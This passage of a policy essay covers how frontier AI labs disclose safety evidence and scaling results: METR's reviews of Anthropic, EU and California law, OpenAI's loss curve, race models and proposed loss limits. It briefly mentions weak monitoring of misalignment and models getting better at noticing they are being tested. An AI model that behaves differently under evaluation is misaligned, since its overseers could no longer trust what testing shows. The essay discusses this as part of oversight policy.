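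The self-driving car industry provides better evidence. In a 2025 study, people in the industry told researchers that companies were reluctant to share crash data because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. AI labs have similar incentives, but safety knowledge is unusually valuable to car companies because they can't sell rides until they have shown that their cars are safe.

Whatever the motive for secrecy, two labs may solve the same problem separately while a third releases a model without the solution. Outside researchers have to guess what the labs are doing, and may leave an obvious problem alone because they assume a lab is already working on it.

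### Letting a reviewer look

A lab can show its private evidence to a reviewer who agrees not to publish all of it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has reviewed such evidence several times in 2026, under varying terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR stated that nothing the companies redacted was important to its conclusions, with exceptions that it marked in the text.

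In October, METR reviewed what Anthropic's August risk report said about misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or stop its publication, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's comments but changed none of their conclusions.

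The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. They had little confidence in the company's ability to rule out misalignment. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without the review, readers of the public report could not have known that it gave too favourable an impression.

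The next project went deeper, but less of it was made public. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models and let them interview its staff. They concluded in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI's contribution probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

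Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and one of the researchers behind OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drove Anthropic's speedup would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

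METR did have the right to say whether its conclusions depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a useful safeguard because it shows readers where evidence is missing, but they still can't judge that evidence for themselves. That matters more than usual because, by METR's account, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. One sceptic of rapid acceleration, quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), complained that the report "is missing too much".

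The assessment also showed that released models can be a misleading guide to progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi argues that public models alone could suggest a steady pace with a single jump at Claude Mythos. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Including Anthropic's internal models raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times and makes the steady pace much harder to believe.

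On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own threshold for an early warning. Such disagreements are a good reason to have reviewers, because nobody without access to the private evidence could have raised this one with much authority.

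Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that a reviewer's verdict isn't enough, and that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can so that readers can form their own views. Other labs could then copy safety methods that work. Companies mostly learn about each other's methods from public documents, since sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from going faster, could help set safety standards. People could also tell a careful reviewer from one that was too friendly to the company.

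METR can do this work only if the companies cooperate. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff much the same access to its offices and researchers as an employee has. Mother Jones notes that such access depends on company policy, and that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company it relies on for access.

### What the law requires

Governments can demand some of this information, but the main laws on frontier AI send most of it to officials. The table shows who receives what under the EU's AI Act and under SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026:

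| Information | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU and national authorities, on request | nobody |
| Architecture and number of parameters | the same authorities, and companies that build on the model | nobody |
| Training data | details to the authorities, a summary to the public | nobody |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | EU authorities, for the largest models | the public, in summary; the state, for models in internal use |
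| Serious safety incidents | EU authorities | the state |

The EU's AI Act covers training in more detail. A developer must document its training methods, compute, training time and the reasons for its main design choices. Those reasons might include a scaling experiment that settled the model's size, but the developer doesn't have to report the experiment's results. Developers must also notify the European Commission within two weeks if a model reaches 10^25 FLOP, or as soon as they know that it will.

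The public summary of the training data contains very little information about scale. The Commission's template lets developers give the amount of text as one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla and Llama 2 would all fall in that range.

SB 53 is mainly about risk. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a report, normally every three months, on the risks of models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or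 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

Both laws protect trade secrets. Under the AI Act, officials can see a lab's secrets but must keep them confidential. Under SB 53, a company may remove trade secrets from the documents it publishes. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. The reports it sends to the state are exempt from California's public records law. A scaling curve or a list of failed experiments would probably qualify as a trade secret under either law, if a lab ever had to include one.

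Newer laws don't change this much. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. Since January 2026, another California law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish a general description of their training data. xAI sued to block it, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

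The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model for that purpose. SB 53 gives California no such power. It requires companies to say whether they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require companies to give them access to their models.

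## What did OpenAI's 2026 figures reveal?

None of these laws requires a lab to publish its scaling results. OpenAI published some anyway on 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Pachocki. The post opens with a plot of pretraining loss for OpenAI's models, from GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, to a model it had not yet released. Pachocki wants labs to use loss to set common limits on development. He accepted that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

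### A test made of private code

The plot shows how well each model predicts OpenAI's own internal code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test as a fixed snapshot that OpenAI keeps out of training. Pachocki chose this measure because OpenAI relies on it more than any other to judge its pretraining progress.

Private code makes a good test because the models can't have memorised it. People copy public text from site to site, so a passage held out of the training data may still appear there in another form. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI staff who call the internal codebase their best held-out test and joke that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code). OpenAI had already used internal code for its GPT-4 forecast.

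But code is only one kind of text. The plot leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because, given their training data, their skill at predicting code is a poor measure of their general ability. Pachocki admits that this shows how much the results depend on the choice of test.

### Reading the numbers

Pachocki reports log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss. The post doesn't specify the logarithm's base. The conversions below assume natural logarithms, which are standard for this measure, so perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

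| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An unnamed model | 0.76 | 2.14 | new results on open mathematics problems |
| Expected window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | unknown |

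A perplexity of 2.14 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.14 equally likely tokens. Its uncertainty varies, because much of any program is easy to predict, such as a closing bracket or a name that has just appeared, while the start of a new step can be very hard. A model that assigned the right token a probability of 95% three times out of four, and 5.6% the fourth time, would have a loss of about 0.76.

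Small differences in loss per token add up over a passage. Between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.15 per token. Over 100 tokens, perhaps ten lines of code, the difference adds up to 15, so the newer model gives a typical passage of that length about 3.3 million times the probability that GPT-4 gave it.

The post's most striking result is in mathematics. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year. When it switched to the model at 0.76, answers to questions that Pachocki and his colleagues had long thought about began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027.

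There is much less evidence for the next window. Pachocki says only that he extrapolated from recent progress, and he doesn't know which abilities to expect. The window includes the point where perplexity equals 2, but there is no mathematical reason for new abilities to appear there.

### Almost three flat years

The loss curve falls unevenly. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2, from late 2025, had almost the same loss as GPT-4, from early 2023. GPT-4.5 was the main exception in between. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, then dropped steeply to GPT-6.2, and the unreleased model's loss was lower still.

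People who suspected in late 2024 that pretraining had stalled were therefore partly right. For almost three years, OpenAI's main models became much more useful but hardly any better at predicting the company's code. But those who concluded that pretraining could bring no further gains were wrong.

The flat stretch also fits Epoch AI's inference, made from outside OpenAI, that the company had put its effort into post-training a smaller model for GPT-5. GPT-5.2 had a higher loss than GPT-4.5, although it came out months later.

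Pretraining can improve even when the loss stays flat. If GPT-4o was much smaller than GPT-4, as its lower price suggests, then OpenAI had learned to reach the same loss with a smaller model. The plot wouldn't show this gain because it doesn't give the models' sizes.

Pachocki attributes the fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. He adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

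Some earlier remarks support this account. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Pachocki called recent progress surprisingly slow and promised significant improvements soon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the model was the result of two years of research and in many ways a beginning. Companies often promise much better products, but here the steepest part of the fall did come afterwards. Outsiders still have only OpenAI's account of how much of the fall came from research, compute or automation.

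### What the plot leaves out

Each point in the plot has a date and a loss, but OpenAI didn't publish the compute, amount of training text, number of parameters or method behind it.

A rough calculation shows how much the missing compute figures matter. With the exponent of 0.05 from the 2020 scaling paper, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times the compute, though that exponent came from web text and may be well off for code. OpenAI might have used 37 times as much compute as for GPT-4, found techniques with a combined multiplier of 37 and used no more compute than before, or tripled the compute and found a multiplier of about 12. All three would produce the same point on the plot, but a rival would need much more compute to copy the first than the second.

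OpenAI revealed that pretraining was still improving and how far it had come, but not the recipe or how the improvement scaled with compute.

Anthropic soon disclosed a little about compute. On 4 December its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Many had taken far less, according to the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released in 2025, is at least five times 10^26 FLOP.

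McCandlish also said that many recent gains had come from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He conceded that disclosing the figure had a competitive downside.

This counts somewhat against the view that compute explains 80 to 90% of progress at the frontier. But the regression behind that figure used data only up to March 2025, and McCandlish counted only the compute used to train each model, not the large amount a lab also needs to find better algorithms. He also gave an upper limit for most models rather than a figure for each, so nobody can plot Anthropic's loss against compute either.

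### Microsoft's 0.819

Microsoft used OpenAI's scale to compare one of its own models with OpenAI's. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced that MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819, or a perplexity of about 2.27. He described it as roughly comparable to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. MAI-2 Base scored much better than GPT-4.5 on this test but worse than OpenAI's newest models.

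Microsoft's and OpenAI's scores can be compared directly because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test set and both companies' models split text into tokens in the same way. Suleyman called this access a special case. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports him as saying that labs' scores are not directly comparable, which is generally true but does not apply to these two scores.

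Loss is averaged per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose one lab's tokenizer splits a 400-character piece of code into 100 tokens and another's splits it into 80. If each lab's model gives the whole piece the same probability, the two models are equally good, and both have a total loss of, say, 80. But the first has a loss of 0.80 per token and the second has a loss of 1.00. That gap is as large as all of OpenAI's progress from GPT-3.5 to a loss of 0.79.

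Suleyman suggested that labs might need to report bits per byte instead:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (0.693 × number of bytes)

Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts the loss to bits. Both models in the example score 0.29. Pachocki describes a language model as a compressor, because a program can use its predictions to store text in less space, with the most likely tokens taking the least space. Either model could compress the example's 400 bytes, or 3,200 bits, to about 115 bits.

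Anyone could convert OpenAI's published figures if they knew how many bytes of its code make up an average token. OpenAI didn't say.

Bits per byte would let labs compare models that use different tokenizers, but differences in training data would still skew the results. A lab that trains on more code will do better on a test made of code, even if its model is worse at everything else. Labs also need to use the same test, which is hard to share without letting it leak into someone's training data. Pachocki acknowledges the difficulty and believes labs can find ways to compare their models once they agree to be open.

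The tokenizer might even distort comparisons within OpenAI's curve. The company switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the plot may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's 0.91 would become 0.96 on the new scale. GPT-4o would then be a clear improvement on GPT-4, and the flat stretch would be partly an artifact of the switch. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't explain the fall in 2026.

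### How low can the loss go?

Nobody knows the lowest loss that a perfect model could reach on OpenAI's code. Pachocki expects measured progress to slow as models approach that limit, and each small gain to reflect a larger improvement in ability than before.

The position of the floor changes the meaning of every figure in the post. What a model can still improve is the part of its loss above the floor, and the table shows how much of that part each step removes under three invented floors:

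| If the floor is | From GPT-4 (0.91) to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 29% | 19% |
| 0.60 | 48% | 44% |
| 0.65 | 58% | 64% |

If the floor on the loss is low, the step into Pachocki's window is clearly smaller than the step OpenAI has already taken. If the floor is 0.65, the step is larger, even though the loss falls by less than half as much. If the floor is above 0.70, no model can reach the window unless it was trained on the test data.

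OpenAI's formula for forecasting GPT-4's loss included a constant for the floor, so the company must have had an estimate of it in 2023, but it didn't publish the value. The estimate might not have been much use, because it depended on extending a curve far beyond the measured points.

### Better models with the same loss

A more serious problem is that the loss does not measure the gains from reasoning, as Pachocki concedes. thezvi thinks a measure of pretraining alone leaves out at least half the picture.

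Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling paper at OpenAI and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he also published Anthropic's loss curve. thezvi had expected the securities rules that apply after a share offering to delay any such release until at least 14 December.

Kaplan compared the losses with an index Anthropic uses to score models' overall capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these values for OpenAI's models:

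| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

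These numbers show that nobody can rank finished models by their loss. They are weaker evidence against Pachocki's main claim that pretraining creates abilities and later training draws them out. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length but not GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, so comparing the last two is the table's fairest test of pretraining. Of those two, the model with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to relying on it as a limit.

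PYMNTS reports another objection from researchers at Google DeepMind, that a low loss doesn't prove a model is accurate. They are right, because a model that predicts text well will also predict the mistakes in it. But Pachocki presents the loss as a sign of what a model could learn to do, not as a measure of truthfulness.

It is harder to show that the lower loss caused the new abilities. thezvi accepts that the mathematical results arrived with the model at 0.76, but asks how much of the link exists only because everything about the models improves over time. A newer model usually also has newer post-training, which could explain much of the gain in ability.

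OpenAI could test this by training several pretrained models with different losses using the same reinforcement learning, then testing them on the same problems. The post reports no such experiment. The closest public evidence is probably the comparison by Khatri and colleagues, in which the larger pretrained model gained more from reinforcement learning. That supports Pachocki's claim, but the comparison involved only two models, which differed in size and architecture as well as in how well they predicted text.

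### Is the steep fall real?

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it, according to thezvi, who doubts this but considers it possible. OpenAI admits that the test contains only a little code.

A small test would hardly produce the fall by itself. It makes each loss less certain, but every model predicts the same code, so an unusually easy sample is easy for all of them, and most of the error cancels out when the models are compared.

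A bias that favours newer models would be more worrying. For example, if OpenAI took its snapshot recently and AI wrote some of the code in it, a model trained on a lot of similar AI-written code would do better on the test than GPT-4 did, even if it were no better at predicting what people write. Outsiders can't rule this out because OpenAI hasn't given the snapshot's date. OpenAI could check by testing the same models on older code or on ordinary prose.

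Anthropic's curve offers a partial check, because it comes from different models and a different test. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan says that readers can compare the shapes of the two labs' curves but not their heights. Anthropic's curve also has a flat stretch, across the three Sonnet models. It ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports a sharp drop in loss for the November model. A quirk of OpenAI's codebase couldn't have caused that drop. A bias towards AI-written text could have affected both labs, but the November model also scored well above Anthropic's best released model on the capability index, which doesn't depend on the loss.

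## Does showing rivals your progress make a race safer?

OpenAI published its loss figures to help labs slow down together, but a rival that sees the figures might speed up instead. Researchers have built simple mathematical models of this problem since at least 2013. In these models, the effect of showing progress depends on how close the rivals are, how much they mind losing and how much luck affects the outcome.

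### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

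A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 1 − e if a rival does, where e stands for enmity. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. When e is 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster, and when e is 0, it doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose two teams are racing, with e = 1 and µ = 2. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability, each does best by setting safety at half that capability. A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.60, so A wins by 0.75 to 0.60, with a 25% risk of disaster.

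When A and B can see each other's capability, B can beat a safety level of 0.75 from A by cutting its own to just under 0.45. B will do so, because it gets nothing if A wins. A therefore has to cut its safety to 0.30, where B could tie only by taking no precautions at all. A still wins, but the risk of disaster is now 70%.

But if B is far behind, letting A see B's capability makes the race safer. Suppose B's capability is 0.3. If A can't see that, it still chooses a precaution level of 0.75, and the risk is still 25%. If A can see it, A can take full precautions and win anyway, so the risk falls to zero.

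Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives these risks of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the top row, the teams are bitter rivals and openness makes the race more dangerous. In the bottom row, they are less hostile, cutting corners matters more than ability, and openness makes the race safer than if each team knew only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues summarise their result as showing that more information increases the danger, but their formulas support that only for some values of e and µ. The effect of openness also depends on the number of teams. With five teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is about 67% whether or not the teams know each other's capability.

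In both rows, the race is safest when teams don't even know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to that state, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would succeed. A scaling experiment gives a lab part of that knowledge. If the model is right, such experiments could make a race more dangerous even if nobody publishes them.

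The results depend on strong assumptions: there is one race with one prize, the team with the higher score always wins, only the winner's precautions matter, and seeing a rival's capability doesn't help a team improve its own. But real labs release models every few months, and an accident at a lab in second place could still do a lot of harm.

### When the better team can lose

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. They had countries and military technology in mind, including advanced AI. In their version, a team with a higher score is more likely to win but not certain to:

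probability of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is the team's score minus its rival's, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A team with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50.

When m is low, cutting corners gains a team little, so both teams are careful. When m is high and the teams are hostile, openness can be more dangerous than secrecy, because two teams that know they are close will both cut corners. In the main example (an enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44), openness is safer when m is below 6. A little luck quickly makes an open race between close rivals less dangerous, whereas under secrecy a weak team still takes risks because it fears it is behind.

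Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Accurate information might have prevented the rush. But accurate information sped up the satellite race, because the launch of Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. The United States revived a delayed project and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race.

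A handful of chosen cases can't test the theory, and the missile case fits it only partly. The United States learned in 1961 that it was far ahead, but it kept building and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

The history of the atomic bomb is more relevant to scaling laws. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. It then spent far more and worried less about safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat such certainty as a sign of high decisiveness. An accurate scaling law makes labs similarly certain about what their money will buy. Publishing one may therefore make a race more decisive as well as more open, and in the researchers' model openness is most dangerous when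 decisiveness is high.

### Sharing methods and sharing results

In these models, a team that sees its rival's progress learns only where the rival stands. A published scaling result may also help the team that reads it catch up. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) treats openness about methods separately from openness about capabilities.

If everyone has the same algorithms, labs differ mainly in their compute and data, so more of them are close to the frontier. The leader may then be unable to stop for safety work. Bostrom describes a safeguard that takes six months to design and test after the rest of an AI is finished. A lab that is eight months ahead can do this work and still be first, but a lab that is two months ahead can't. Publishing a technique with a compute multiplier of 2, worth about five months, could take away most of the lead a lab needs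 for this work.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of competition between states, gives another reason to worry about helping followers. In its model, a follower with low capability uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

Openness about capabilities gives governments and the public time to prepare, and can direct safety research to where people will need it. It doesn't require a lab to reveal technical details. Bostrom still calls its effects mixed, because it might intensify a race. It would also show a government when to take over the leading project.

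Bostrom is more positive about labs sharing safety techniques that don't reveal too much else, and about labs sharing their goals. Labs that expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners. In the two-team model, this means a lower e.

In Bostrom's terms, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper mostly disclosed methods and OpenAI's 2026 plot mostly discloses capabilities, which makes the plot the safer kind of disclosure. But the two kinds can't be fully separated, because rivals who see a loss of 0.76 learn that someone has found a way to reach it. By Wiener's argument, knowing that already helps them.

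Sharing methods can also be part of a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact sometimes holds without outside enforcement, depending partly on how far ahead the leader is.

### A common limit on loss

In OpenAI's post, Pachocki proposes that labs go beyond watching each other and agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they won't cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of a model's chain of thought. After the first limit, labs would agree on others. By the time anyone first used a model in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, they would also have shared rules for evaluating such models and for challenging a developer's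 argument that its model is safe. He expects today's methods of checking a model's behaviour to work less well in that range, and models to become better at noticing that they are being tested.

The two-team model shows why such an agreement could help. A and B again have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, but e is now 0.5. If they can see each other and have no agreement, A sets its safety at 0.6, and the expected payoffs are 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. If both take full precautions, A wins safely and both teams do better, with payoffs of 1 and 0.5. But B could then secretly cut its safety to just under 0.7, win, and expect about 0.7 instead of 0.5, so A should sign only if it can check what B is doing.

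It's difficult to measure how careful a rival is being. Loss is easier to measure, so under Pachocki's limit, labs would promise not to go beyond a certain point instead of promising to be careful.

A lab can also forecast loss from smaller runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so it could tell in advance that a planned run would probably cross the limit. Tests of a finished model's abilities come much later. A limit on compute could also be applied before a run, but it would miss gains from better methods, which is why Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, prefers a limit on loss.

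Cotra, also at METR, called loss a natural measure on which to base limits and hoped other companies would publish theirs. thezvi argues that the figures don't have to be comparable between labs at first, because each lab's own curve shows whether it is speeding up. Microsoft and Anthropic both published figures within two weeks, which suggests that one lab's disclosure can encourage others. But publishing a number is much easier than agreeing to stop at one, and PYMNTS points out that Pachocki set no first limit or date. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters reported that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

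### How a limit could fail

A lab that reached the limit could keep improving its model through post-training. OpenAI's models went from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss, so a limit on loss alone could have allowed that whole advance. Pachocki also mentions "other measurements", but the proposal would need to specify which ones.

The figures would also be easy to manipulate. Labs normally want a low loss, but under a limit a lab might want its loss to look higher than it is. It could train on less text like that in the test, or report the loss of an earlier version of the model. Even switching to a tokenizer that produced 3% fewer tokens would raise a per-token loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Labs could prevent the tokenizer trick by reporting bits per byte, but someone would still have to check that they had tested the right model.

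Published figures might also encourage rivals to go faster. Pachocki means his forecast of new abilities around 0.70 as a warning, but a rival could treat it as a target. There is no good evidence yet about which effect is stronger, because the post is only two weeks old and a lab that sped up in response would have little reason to announce it.

A common limit would also reduce the leader's head start, which Bostrom wants it to keep for safety work. The leader would reach the limit first and wait while the others caught up. When the labs met the milestone and lifted the limit, they might all be close together, which is the most dangerous situation in an open, decisive race. In the two-team model with visible capabilities, a gap of zero leads to no precautions at all. Better monitoring might make up for this by making each model safer, and labs that had kept one agreement might find it easier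 to make the next.

The limit would also bind only the labs that accepted it. Hindustan Times asks whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models would accept it. If an open-weight developer didn't accept the limit and exceeded it, anyone could download the resulting model.

### Evaluators instead of figures

Dario Amodei's plan relies more on outside evaluators than on a published number. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier company give these evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei calls this the key to verifying any agreement to slow down, and compares it to bank regulation, in which supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on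 limits, and governments would try to reach a wider agreement.

An evaluator inside a lab could catch tricks that a published curve would hide, such as a switch to post-training or a test of the wrong model. The lab wouldn't have to show its rivals anything. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised this access, but according to thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, neither has provided it in full, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

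In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that safety techniques can spread once a lab publishes them, which is consistent with Bostrom's view. Amodei also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A lab that publishes evidence of its lead probably speeds it up further.

In July 2026, AI company employees published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for coordinating the pace of AI development. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes the letter as saying that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The Decoder stresses that the employees asked for the ability to slow down, not for a pause. They didn't ask labs to publish anything, and Fortune (2026) called the letter's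 wording careful and slightly vague.

Even so, some sharing of information seems necessary for the request to work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are developed, so someone has to define that level and find out which labs are near it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which two people would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. Without a way to check on the others, each lab has good reason to keep going.

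### Legal obstacles

A company that sells shares to the public has to consider investors when it publishes technical figures, such as Anthropic's loss curve. After its share offering, Anthropic was in a "quiet period" until 14 December, when it was supposed to be cautious about what it said. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act, investors can sue if the filing used to sell them shares was misleading or left out an important fact they needed. thezvi asks why the loss curve wasn't in the filing if Anthropic already had it. Investors could also challenge every choice behind the curve, such as which test Anthropic used and which models it included.

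Securities law makes disclosure riskier and more expensive but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic still published its curve on 4 December, and Microsoft has been a listed company for decades. The law may also weaken a lab's promises. thezvi notes that Anthropic states in its filing that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". That is sensible legal caution, but a rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic would have reason to take it into account.

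Competition law is a bigger obstacle to an agreed limit. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without asking whether it had a good purpose. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a coordinated pause this way. A safety defence might not help, since the Supreme Court rejected one from engineers who had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that it would endanger the public. Companies that lose such cases may have to pay three times the damage they caused.

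A limit on loss would have the same problem, since labs would be agreeing not to build certain products. Features that would make the limit effective, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that the labs had made an agreement. Publishing a curve independently is much less risky. But Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, says fear of competition law may deter labs even from useful cooperation such as joint safety tests and sharing information.

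*Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes a version in which one auditor tests several developers' models, and every developer pauses if any model fails. Felstead thinks separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend than a direct agreement between developers, but not clearly safe. If Congress required labs to stop at a certain threshold, most of the problem would disappear, because the labs would be obeying a law rather than conspiring. Felstead saw no sign in June that Congress was about to pass such a law.

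### Publishing or reporting in confidence

A lab could report its progress to an auditor or a government instead of publishing it. The EU can already ask for a model's training compute in confidence, but a scheme for enforcing limits would need loss figures and the tests behind them. The main differences are these:

| | What rivals learn | Who can check the figures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
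| Publishing the loss | the lab's position and recent pace | outsiders, but only in part | may encourage a close rival |
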